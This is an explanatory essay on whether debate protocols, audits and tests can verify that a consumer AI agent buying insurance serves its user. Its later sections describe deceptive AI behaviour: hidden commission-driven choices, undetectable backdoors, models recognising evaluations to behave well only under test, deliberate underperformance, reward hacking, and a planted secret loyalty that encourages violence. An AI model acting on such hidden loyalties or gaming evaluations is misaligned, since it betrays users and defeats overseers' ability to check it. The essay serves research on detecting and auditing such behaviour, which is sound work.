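The parties may also use the same words but have different programs in mind. The agent reported that it had found the best cover for the money. Suppose policy A costs £300 a year and pays up to £200,000, policy B costs £450 and pays up to £400,000, and the house would cost £180,000 to rebuild. A program that finds the cheapest policy covering the rebuild returns A. A program that finds the most cover per pound returns B, with £889 against £667. If the agent bought B and the debate runs on the second program, the agent wins with a flawless argument that no rival can refute. Soundness doesn't protect the woman, because the claim is true in the language that the debate was about.

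### Four questions in one

The loyalty question has four parts, and they differ in how close anyone can come to writing down the program that would decide them.

| Part | In the insurance example |
|---|---|
| Record | Did the agent read all the policies, and did it mention the commission before it bought one? |
| Choice | Was this policy the best one for her, and did the agent pick it for that reason? |
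| Disposition | What will the agent do at renewal, or when she has a claim against the insurer that pays the commission? |
| Interest | Does serving her mean doing what she asked, what she would want on reflection, or what is good for her? |

In law, a *fiduciary* is someone with a duty to act in another person's interests, such as a guardian or a lawyer. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a fiduciary must at a minimum disclose conflicts of interest, and a conflict calls for adequate disclosure, removal or a refusal to serve. The paper adds that this duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (2026) calls for a duty of loyalty on the developers and deployers of consumer agents. In the woman's case, that duty would fall on the supplier.

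*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known definition of loyalty for AI. Under this definition, a system is loyal to the degree that its designers made it minimise and reveal conflicts of interest and put users' interests first. Loyalty can sensibly be a matter of degree, but a formal language either contains an input or doesn't, so someone would have to add a cut-off.

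The record question comes closest to being one a program could decide. If the log is complete, finding out whether the agent disclosed the commission mostly means searching everything it sent her before the purchase for a statement about it. Some judgement remains, since a line on page 30 of an attachment may not count as telling her, but she can settle that if someone shows her the page. The answer matters even if the agent bought the best policy on the market, because the duty to disclose a conflict doesn't depend on how the purchase turned out.

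The choice question covers both whether the policy was best for her and why the agent chose it. The first is the kind of question the oracle was introduced for, so a program can decide it once she has said what she is looking for. The second is harder. Imagine two agents that buy the same poor policy, one because of the commission and the other because it misread the flood clause. Their actions may be identical, but only the first agent was disloyal. Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026), a framework for testing agents against contracts, treats loyalty and care as separate duties, alongside obedience and disclosure. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* likewise observes that a guardian must act in the child's best interests but that few people expect guardians to be perfect. A program that checked only the quality of the policy would judge the agent that misread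 the clause disloyal, and it would pass an agent that chose a policy for the commission if the best insurer happened to be the one paying it.

Someone could define the motive by its effects. They could run the agent a thousand times with the commission attached to one insurer and a thousand times with it attached to another, and see whether its choices change with the commission. This test is precise, although it needs copies of the agent, and it would distinguish the two agents above. It would miss an agent that favours one company, whoever pays, because it learned about insurance from that company's marketing. Another test could look for that bias, but nobody can show that the list of tests is complete. Commissions also aren't the only suspect motive. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agent also falls short of the loyalty that the law expects of human agents if it deprives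 its principal of a benefit by putting its own values above hers, even when the developer instilled those values to prevent harm.

For the disposition question the program is easy to write in outline. Let $S$ be a set of situations, let $a(s)$ be what the agent would do in situation $s$, and let the oracle say whether the woman would accept that as loyal. The agent passes if

$$\mathcal{O}(s, a(s)) = 1 \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

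Debate suits this form because a rival only has to name one situation in which the agent would fail her. Choosing $S$ is difficult, however. If it contains every possible input, almost any present-day agent fails, because some contrived input will make it misbehave. Limiting $S$ to the situations she is likely to meet may leave out the rare ones in which she most needs a loyal agent, such as the week after a fire.

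Writers on AI loyalty agree that the agent should put the user first, but they describe the user's interests differently. Greenwood, in *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, imagines a man who needs a dishwasher and an agent that gives priority to his *stated* interests. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* has the agent understand the user's *intent*. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* requires the agent to act in the user's *best* interests, and a Consumer Reports standard for AI financial products makes the consumer's *financial* interests the primary objective. These may coincide when the user wants a dishwasher, but they may differ if the woman lives near a river and asks for the cheapest policy, which excludes floods.

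| Whose or which interests | What a loyal agent might do |
|---|---|
| Her stated interests | Buy the cheapest policy |
| Her intent | Find out whether she knew about the exclusion |
| Her best interests | Buy a dearer policy that covers floods |
| Her financial interests, read narrowly | Perhaps buy nothing, since insurers have to charge more on average than they pay out |

No program decides between these rows, because we get a program for the other three questions by choosing a row. The woman could hold a debate about which row to choose only if everyone already agreed on an $M$ for "what counts as serving her", and they would disagree about that $M$ in the same way.

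### When something matters more than the question

Even if everyone agrees on the question, a human judge may rule on a different one. The alignment researcher Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that if the judge cares about consequences, sufficiently capable debaters will stop answering the question they were asked.

In his example the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4. Bob describes something people could do at once to make human extinction less likely, and argues convincingly that rewarding such answers is best for the world. The judge can use Bob's plan whoever wins, having already read it. But in training, the verdict also shapes what the debaters say next time, and the judge would like more answers like Bob's. Bob could add a "4" at the start, but if answers have a maximum length, the direct answer takes up space that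 could hold more valuable information. The judge ends up asking which answer of that length would do the most good, and this seldom depends on the original question.

Collman gives a plainer version, in which people in a burning building ask when they should have lunch. One debater says that there is a fire, and the other says one o'clock. Hardly anyone would reward the second debater. Both statements are true and nobody has deceived the judge, but the debate has not answered the question.

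One commenter objected that if rewarding such answers is a bad idea, a rational judge will see that and refuse, and if it's a good idea, there is no problem. Collman replied that rewarding them will sometimes be right, which makes the wrong cases harder to spot. If well-behaved systems sometimes ignore the question, then ignoring it is no longer much evidence that a system is misaligned. He is over 99 per cent confident in the argument for optimal play, and about 70 per cent confident that, in practice, he hasn't overlooked a trivial fix and people can't safely ignore the problem.

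He considers a judge devoted to following rules but finds this remedy unconvincing, because a debater might argue her out of the rules and because few people would want a system built on such inflexible values. Restricting the answers to yes or no does seem to him to remove the problem in practice, which suits the theorems because they deal only in yes-or-no questions. But sometimes the only safe answer is to point out a misunderstanding in the question, and "does my agent serve me?" may well be such a question. A yes or no can also have consequences of its own. The agent might argue that a verdict of disloyalty would leave the woman with nobody to handle a claim already under way, and she might find it loyal for that reason.

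### What to tell the judge

A judge who is willing to follow instructions still has to be told what they are. The issue doesn't arise in the theorems because their judge is an algorithm, and its code is its instructions. For human judges, Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, argued over what the instructions should be. Their test case was a judge who can add only two numbers and wants the sum of a long list. One debater says the sum is 92. The other says it is 91, with 50 from the first half and 41 from the second. The judge can confirm that 50 and 41 make 91, but can't tell whether the sums of the two halves are right.

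Demski first considered telling the judge to rule for whichever side seems more likely to be correct. Early in training, neither debater deserves much trust, so the second debater gains nothing by splitting the list. It also gains little by catching its opponent in a lie, because that doesn't show its own total is right. Late in training, the judge has learned that the debater who answers first is usually correct and believes that debater whatever the other says, so the first debater has no reason to justify anything. Demski's alternatives also had faults. If an unrefuted statement counts as true, the last speaker has the advantage. If whichever debater is caught in a falsehood first loses, the safest strategy is to say as little as possible that the judge could check.

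Christiano answered that the judge's instructions should depend on how many steps of the debate are left. When none remain, the judge makes a best guess. When $N+1$ steps remain and neither side challenges the other, the judge assumes that each could have defended its statements in a debate of $N$ steps. When the debaters disagree about a sub-claim, they debate that alone and the judge rules only on that. Under these norms, the debater who offers the two halves beats one who offers nothing. An opponent who thinks the 50 is wrong has to say so and defend another number. Circular arguments don't help much, because the judge is still uncertain when the steps run out, and that uncertainty carries back up to the original claim.

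Christiano considered it an open research question how much a judge may infer from a claim's ability to survive $N$ steps. Demski remained sceptical that debate would drive debaters to arguments that end in checkable statements, since a flaw might lie too deep for the debate to reach. Their disagreement bears on what a debate decides. Under Christiano's instructions, the judge learns which claim would hold up for a certain number of rounds, but the woman wants to know whether the agent served her. The two answers agree only if the debate is long enough to reveal the truth.

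### How long is long enough?

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a simple model of debate. Its *debate environment* consists of a set of possible worlds with a probability for each, a set of questions, a set of answers, experiments the judge can perform, and a function $\tau(q, a, w)$ that measures how far answer $a$ to question $q$ is from the truth in world $w$. If the question is which restaurant to visit, $\tau$ could measure how dissatisfied the diner would be. The designer of a debate can change its rules but not $\tau$, so this model also takes the meaning of the question as given. A debate is *truth-promoting* if optimal play always leads to an answer with $\tau = 0$.

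They then study the special case of *feature debate*. A world is an infinite list of features $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, each a number from 0 to 1, and the correct answer to the question is the value of some function $f$ of them. Both debaters know the world and state their answers. They then take turns revealing features, $N$ each. The model leaves out lies, because the judge can check any one feature and penalise a false report. At the end, the judge computes the average of $f$ over all worlds that fit the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins. The judge does not account for the debaters choosing features that favour their own answers.

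To apply this to the agent, let each feature be 1 if a particular choice was loyal and 0 if it wasn't, with both equally likely beforehand. The question is whether the first $K$ choices were all loyal:

$$f = w_1 \wedge w_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge w_K.$$

Suppose they were, so that the right answer is 1. If $K = 3$ and $N = 3$, the honest debater reveals all three choices, the judge's average is 1, and the honest debater wins. Kovařík and Carey prove that this happens whenever $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, because either debater can then reveal everything relevant without help.

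Now let $K = 10$ and keep $N = 3$. The honest debater reveals three loyal choices, and the opponent reveals three features that have nothing to do with the matter. Seven choices remain unknown, so the judge's average is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^7 = \tfrac{1}{128},$$

or about 0.8 per cent. Optimal debaters will both give that as their answer, and the judge will conclude that a perfectly loyal agent is almost certainly disloyal. If one of the ten choices had been disloyal, a single argument would have exposed it. In this model a short debate can expose disloyalty but can't establish loyalty.

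A dishonest debater can also waste the honest debater's time. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which one feature reveals an unlikely problem and another reveals an equally unlikely fix. Each time the dishonest debater brings up such a problem, the honest one has to spend a turn explaining it away, until the judge's patience runs out.

As a common-sense check, they suggest measuring how much the debaters' rewards change when the speaking order is reversed. A large change is a sign that the debate isn't tracking the truth, but the absence of change doesn't show that it is. In the example with ten choices, the order makes no difference, and the answer is still wrong by 127/128.

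The failure arises partly because debaters can reveal only single features. Kovařík and Carey expect that debates would often be shorter if debaters could make broader claims and had to stand by them. The honest debater could say that all ten choices were loyal, and the opponent would have to name one that wasn't. They also point out that real debaters may not know the world perfectly, especially where the answer depends on human preferences.

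### Knowing disloyalty on sight

Defenders of debate can reasonably reply to the demand for a program that the woman may recognise disloyalty when a rival shows it to her, even if she can't define loyalty. This is why debate treats human judgement as a black box. If $M$ can query an oracle for her judgement, it can be as short as "go through what the agent did and ask at each step whether she finds it acceptable".

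Her judgement doesn't have to be perfectly consistent either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a version where the oracle answers yes with some probability, which the prover has to state. If the prover says that three quarters of raters would find a study flawed and the rival objects, the raters vote, and the prover wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to three quarters. The method saves work only if small changes in these probabilities can't add up to a large change in the final result.

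Suppose an argument has $d$ layers of sub-claims, each with fractional block sensitivity $\rho$. Li and colleagues prove that if Bob and the judge can only query her judgement as a black box, together they need on the order of $\rho^d$ queries to find a flaw reliably. For $\rho = 4$ and five layers, that is about a thousand queries. Knowing how human judgement works internally might reduce that number, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of a person.

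Recognition helps more with some of the four parts of the loyalty question than with others. It is hardly needed for the record question, except in cases like the line on page 30. It helps most with the choice question, where a rival can show the woman the exclusion and a better policy, and she can say which she prefers without ever having stated a rule. But she can't learn from it why the agent chose as it did. The agent that followed the commission and the agent that misread the clause made the same purchase, so she will react to both in the same way unless she also has trustworthy evidence of their reasoning.

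She can judge the disposition question one described situation at a time, so she doesn't have to write a rule for every case. But she still has to rely on someone else's claim about what the agent would do in each situation, and she can't use her sense of disloyalty to decide which situations belong in $S$.

The question about her interest is still unresolved. An oracle has to give the same answer to the same query, or at least the same probability of each answer. Suppose the rival shows the woman the flood exclusion and asks whether the agent served her. She says no. The agent then shows her the message in which she asked for the cheapest policy and asks the same question, and she says yes. Both answers are sincere and about the same purchase. A theorist can make the oracle consistent by treating these as two different queries, since she saw different documents each time. But then the program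 $M$ has to specify which documents she sees, and whoever writes it decides what counts as serving her.

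## Can the verifier examine the agent that the question is about?

Whoever chooses the documents the woman sees also has to obtain them, and she has to be able to trust the documents. The classical theorems avoid this problem because the verifier holds the entire input. Debate allows for an input too large to read, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, by letting the debaters reveal small parts. Irving and colleagues require that whatever the debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". They point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin.

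The woman can check a claim about a flood clause by opening the policy at the page a debater cites. When the dispute is about the agent's loyalty, much of the input is the agent itself, including its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses. The input also includes the agent's training history, the supplier's standing instructions, and the situations the agent will meet.

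| Part of the input | The woman | The supplier | An outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, if the agent runs on the supplier's servers | Yes | If the supplier hands them over |
| Training history | No | Mostly, but not who wrote the text it collected, or why | Whatever the supplier releases |
| Supplier's instructions | Usually not | Yes | If the supplier shows them |
| Future situations | A few, from her own plans | Roughly, from other customers | Only invented ones |

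The auditor also has to trust that the model it receives is the one that serves the woman. Cryptographic proofs can help establish this.

If the supplier publishes the agent's weights, the verifier can look up any of them. A number such as 0.013 means nothing to her, but the theorems don't require her to understand it. Running the agent in a described situation takes a long chain of multiplications and additions. If the debaters disagree about the result, one can point to a false multiplication in the other's calculation, and she can check it. The claim that the agent would be loyal in *every* situation is harder to settle, because the other debater can refute it only by finding a situation in which the agent wouldn't be loyal.

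### Will it ever misbehave?

Even someone who has the weights, the code around them and a complete description of the agent's surroundings has no general method for finding out whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved this for agents that are meant to be *corrigible*, which means that they stay open to correction and shutdown. Let $B$ be any behaviour that violates this. An agent $A$ in surroundings $E$ belongs to the set EVERBAD if it has any chance at all of doing $B$ at any time:

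$$\text{EVERBAD} = \{\langle A, E\rangle : \Pr[A \text{ in } E \text{ ever does } B] > 0\}.$$

The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually halts or runs forever. No algorithm can do this for every program. For any program $P$, we can build an agent that runs $P$, does nothing else while $P$ is running, and does $B$ once if $P$ halts. This agent misbehaves if and only if $P$ halts, so an algorithm that could decide EVERBAD would also solve the halting problem. Therefore, no such algorithm exists. The same argument works if $B$ is "buys the policy that pays the commission".

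Nayebi extends the result to agents that can consult the output of an oversight protocol, and lists debate among the protocols covered. No such protocol can certify, for every agent, that the agent will be safe for all time.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all agents, but a particular agent may be easy to judge. If it always buys the cheapest policy on a fixed list, a quick look at its code is enough. If an agent has a fixed amount of memory, someone could in principle check every state it can reach, although $n$ bits of memory allow $2^n$ states. Someone who runs a misbehaving agent often enough and for long enough will eventually see it misbehave, but no amount of running can prove that an agent never misbehaves.

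The woman doesn't need a guarantee for all time, since she can ask again when the policy comes up for renewal. Nayebi states that over a limited number of steps $H$, a coin-tossing algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of $B$ is exactly zero. The check can also protect the supplier's secrets, because it only has to reveal whether the agent is safe.

Limiting the horizon to $H$ steps makes the question decidable, but a fast check also has to assume that an agent that misbehaves at all does so fairly often. Suppose the verifier checks an agent by running it many times for $H$ steps. If the agent misbehaved in one run out of a hundred, three hundred runs would all look clean only about 5 per cent of the time. But no feasible number of runs can distinguish a probability of zero from one in $2^{100}$. An agent could toss a hundred coins, use the results as the settings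 of a formula's hundred variables, and misbehave only if they make the formula true. Deciding whether that agent is exactly safe means deciding whether any setting makes the formula true. This is satisfiability, an NP-complete problem for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The assumption that misbehaviour is frequent is least reliable when someone has deliberately built in disloyalty, because they would make it rare.

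### Disloyalty that no efficient search can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input carries a secret mark. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The model does well on the bank's test cases. But the company keeps a key that lets it alter a few digits of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it, and it sells this service to applicants. An insurer that bought such a key for the woman's agent could alter a few characters in its policy document to make the agent prefer that policy.

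One of the paper's two ways of building such backdoors uses *digital signatures*. Anyone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The dishonest trainer gives an ordinary model a signature check, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on them. When the signature is valid, the check sets the output.

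The other construction hides the key in the random numbers with which training begins. It applies to a simple kind of network that decides yes or no by the sign of a sum:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the input as a list of numbers, $g_i$ is a list of random numbers of the same length, and $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The $b_i$ are random too, and training adjusts only the $w_i$. An honest trainer draws the $g_i$ from a normal distribution, while a dishonest one draws them so that, for some secret list $k$, every $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts the angle in each cosine by almost exactly half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, $\cos(2\pi \cdot 0.1)$ is about 0.81 and $\cos(2\pi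 \cdot 0.6)$ is about −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign too, and the decision flips.

The two backdoors resist different kinds of inspection. In *black-box* inspection, the auditor can only give the model inputs and look at the outputs, while *white-box* inspection also lets the auditor read the weights.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Works in | any classifier | certain networks with one hidden layer |
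| Black-box inspection | cannot detect it | cannot detect it |
| White-box inspection | may notice the signature check, but cannot find an input that triggers it | cannot detect it, even with the training data and the random numbers |
| After seeing inputs that trigger it | nobody can make a new one without the key | anyone can trigger it on any input |
| Rests on | the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse | the hardness of certain problems about lattices |

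Every "cannot" in the table applies to polynomial-time inspectors. Both assumptions in the last row are standard in cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a single backdoor could combine the strengths of both backdoors.

These results limit what a rival debater can do for the woman. The original debate theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so her rival agent could search all possible policy documents until it found one that triggers the backdoor. A real rival has to work in feasible time, and no feasible search can find a trigger for the signature backdoor, even with access to the weights. The agent's claim to be loyal in every situation would then be false, but nobody could refute it. This doesn't contradict the theorem on doubly-efficient debate, which assumes a program $M$ that the honest debater can run in polynomial time, because checking every possible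 document would take exponential time.

The supplier could use an interactive proof to show a weak verifier that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof would miss the random-number backdoor unless the verifier also supplied the random numbers or made sure they were genuine. The customer and supplier would also have to agree on a training procedure, but a customer often pays a supplier because it knows how to design one. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because the trainer can make a signature backdoor that survives any amount of it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers it, and a dishonest trainer who knows the amount of noise can plan for it.

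Nobody has proved the white-box guarantee for anything like a modern language model, whose layers all change during training. A recent theorem also rules out such a guarantee for one common method of attack. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through *poisoning*, where an attacker adds examples to the training data and labels them according to a secret rule. If training on a thousand such examples installs the rule in the model, then the same training is a way to learn the rule. A defender with access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the procedure and recover it. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

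Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret key was simple, but both stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which the weights don't provide. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers or write the weights directly. The woman's supplier can do both, unlike an outsider who plants documents on the web.

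### Tests that the agent recognises

Instead of reading the agent, the supplier or an auditor could give it imaginary customers and see whether its choices follow the commission. The results predict how the agent will treat the woman only if it behaves the same way with real customers.

Language models can often tell an evaluation from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. They asked 12 models a few questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial model families,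 the newest release scored highest. *EvalDetectBench* builds on a 2025 benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues, where scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents carrying out tasks, the kind of work the woman's agent does.

These figures measure what a model can do when asked, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it notices unprompted. The figures are an upper limit only if the model answers honestly, and the researchers did not test whether it does. Their real transcripts come from public sources and may not resemble any one supplier's traffic.

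Other evidence comes from models that mention, unprompted, that they may be being tested. The safety group Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the share of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In all six models the paper examined, a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity.

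A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, and nobody has good measurements of how often models do behave differently. But the possibility weakens the evidence from a clean result, because an agent that recognises a test is like a sumcheck prover that knows the verifier's draw in advance. Suppose a disloyal agent recognises 80 per cent of tests, behaves well in those, and gives itself away in the rest. If it recognises each test independently of the others, it passes ten in a row about 11 per cent of the time. But all the tests may share a clue, such as insurers that don't exist. In the worst case, the agent notices that clue either in every test or in none, so it has an 80 per cent chance of passing them all, whether there are ten or a thousand.

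More realistic tests would help, but Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) explain in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* why it may be impossible to stop models from recognising some tests. Many dangerous behaviours are possible only in high-stakes tasks that people don't yet give to AI systems, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test whenever it is given such a task. The woman's case is easier in this respect, since people buy insurance every day and a supplier could base its tests on real requests. Several groups have located the internal activity that goes with recognising a test and shown that changing it alters the model's behaviour. People with access to the weights can therefore try to make the agent act as though nobody were testing it, which the woman can't do.

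### What auditors find when something is there

Researchers have measured how well inspection works by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it. In an exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), one team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to identify it. The objective was *reward hacking*, which means pursuing a high score in training rather than the task itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity could recover the objective, but direct questions failed every time under realistic conditions.

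A later exercise was less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team examine ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests. Black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models are too few to give reliable detection rates. They also discount methods that worked only once the investigators knew which models were underperforming.

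Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They installed each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and offered ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

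| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus a second model that feeds the target many openings and lets it complete the text | 58.0% |
| The same, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool in the table needs no access to the weights. Tools that need this access raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models taught from documents, and from 33.5 to 34.4 per cent on the corresponding group taught from conversations. On the models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points. The investigator often had the evidence and failed to use it. For instance, it missed one behaviour after a tool had pointed directly to the relevant kind of programming problem. It also followed false leads when steering produced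 false confessions from a model.

So access to the weights helped less than one might expect, although a better investigator might gain more from it. The models may also have been unusually easy to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model, and that behaviour that developed more gradually might not. All 56 models also had something to find, so the success rates measure how often an audit finds a problem that exists, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none.

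In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe the experiment closest to the woman's problem. They trained models of three sizes to secretly favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of those where a different politician stood to gain.

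They then audited the models without access to the weights, using five methods, including direct questioning and starting the model's reply with the first words of a confession. The amount the auditors knew varied.

| What the auditors knew | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Some models have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and what sets this loyalty off | 0% |
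| Some models have secret loyalties, and whom this one serves | 0 to 17%, depending on model and method |

Knowing the beneficiary made the difference, and someone suspicious of an insurance agent can draw up a short list of possible beneficiaries. Lamerton and Roger suggest going through the candidates and comparing how the model treats each one. They told the auditors everything, then repeated the audit with four other politicians in turn. The loyal behaviour appeared 18 per cent of the time for the actual beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. The comparison is essential because an untrained model sometimes gives loyal-looking answers too. But with 30 insurers, 100 guesses about what triggers the loyalty, and 20 audits for each combination, it would require 60,000 audits.

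The low detection rates come from small samples of 30 attempts for each combination of model, method and level of knowledge. The loyalty was also fragile, and often failed to appear in automated audits even when the auditors knew everything. This fragility makes it harder to detect but less useful to whoever planted it. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-funded attacker could do better. They ran no white-box tests, but cite earlier work in which simple classifiers detected other backdoors from a model's internal activity.

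Access to the training data helped more. The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations, drew 100 conversations from each mixture, and had another model rate how worrying each one was. At a concentration of 12.5 per cent, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent, three of five were, and at 3.125 per cent, one of three. These numbers are tiny, but even at the lowest concentration an investigator would have found a poisoned conversation by reading only the three with the highest rating. In the models trained on these mixtures, the black-box methods found almost nothing, even when the auditors knew the beneficiary.

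Other researchers have shown that training data can pass on a trait through examples that look innocent, and such a monitor would miss those examples. The auditor also has to receive the data that the supplier actually used. A supplier that had trained a loyalty into its agent could remove the poisoned conversations before handing over the data, and the monitor would then find nothing.

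## How reliable must the verifier be, and how reliable are people?

Even if the woman receives complete and genuine documents, she still has to judge them correctly. Unlike the verifier in the theorems, people misread clauses, lose concentration and hope for particular answers. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes they make.

### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that don't

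Random mistakes are easy to correct by majority vote. Suppose each person judges a clause correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent slips of attention. The majority of nine such people is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if 80 per cent of people get the clause wrong because they have seen the same misleading advertisement, the majority of nine is wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely.

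Systematic mistakes do the most damage when a debater can search for them. In the prime-counting game, there are 31 primes below 128, but Alice says there are 32. The judge can test any number correctly except 91, which he, like many people, thinks is prime, although it is 7 times 13. Each time Alice splits a range, she adds the extra prime to the half that contains 91. Bob has to dispute that half because her count for the other half is true. After seven rounds they arrive at 91, the judge declares it prime, and Alice wins. She can beat an honest opponent this way every time, even though the judge is right about 127 of the 128 numbers.

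Bob could still win if the rules let him add that 91 is 7 times 13, provided the judge multiplies correctly and believes the result. So a judge's bias does no harm if the honest debater can break the disputed point into steps that the judge gets right. If there are no such steps, or the judge won't follow them, the bias decides the debate.

### A judge whose answers vary

Doubly-efficient debate can also handle judges whose answers vary. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version for such judges, prover A states the probability that the judge would say yes at every step, as in the example of the flawed study. The two provers then use that probability to draw an answer at random. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers, keep only the fractional part, and record a yes if it is no larger than the probability A stated. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add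 to 1.3, which leaves 0.3 and counts as a yes if A said 0.75.

The joint draw solves a problem that Irving and colleagues left open. If a dishonest debater could choose the random outcomes alone, it could make every step look plausible and still reach a very unlikely result. With a joint draw, neither debater controls the outcome as long as the other draws honestly.

If prover B objects to a stated probability, people vote on that one question. Tiny misstatements can escape the vote, so the theorem needs a guarantee that they won't add up. The program $M$ has to be *$K$-Lipschitz*, which means that for every input $x$ and any other oracle $\mathcal{O}'$,

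$$\Big|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\Big| \;<\; K\cdot\sup_z\Big|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\Big|.$$

The condition is that the probability of a final yes changes by less than $K$ times the largest change in the probability of any single answer.

Suppose a program picks one of a policy's 100 clauses at random and asks whether the woman finds it acceptable. If her probability of accepting each clause falls by one percentage point, so does the probability of a final yes, and $K$ can be barely above 1. A stricter program might require her to accept all 100 clauses. If her probability of accepting each one then falls from 99 to 98 per cent, the probability of a final yes falls from 37 to 13 per cent. This is a drop of just over 23 points for a one-point change, so $K$ must be at least 23.

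The number of people the verifier has to ask grows with $K^2$ and doesn't depend on the length of the computation. For a computation of $T$ steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find a meaningful saving only when $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. The constants are also large. With $K = 1$, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because the verifier has to notice a misstatement of a sixth of a percentage point. The constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer answers.

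This version of debate still takes people's usual answer as the standard, so a mistake that most of them share goes uncorrected.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to model an oracle that is wrong about some questions. The errors could fall on a random set of questions or on an arbitrary set of limited size. The second model is much harder because the errors can lie exactly where a dishonest debater needs them. The judge who is wrong only about 91 is an example of the second model, with a set of size one. Any positive result for the second model would therefore have to exclude exact counts, where one wrong answer changes the total.

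### When the person makes a mistake in the check

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, uses a different model, in which claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of them. The verifier is a person, who may carry out a check wrongly. The only prover is a language model. The person asks it for details, checks them, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails.

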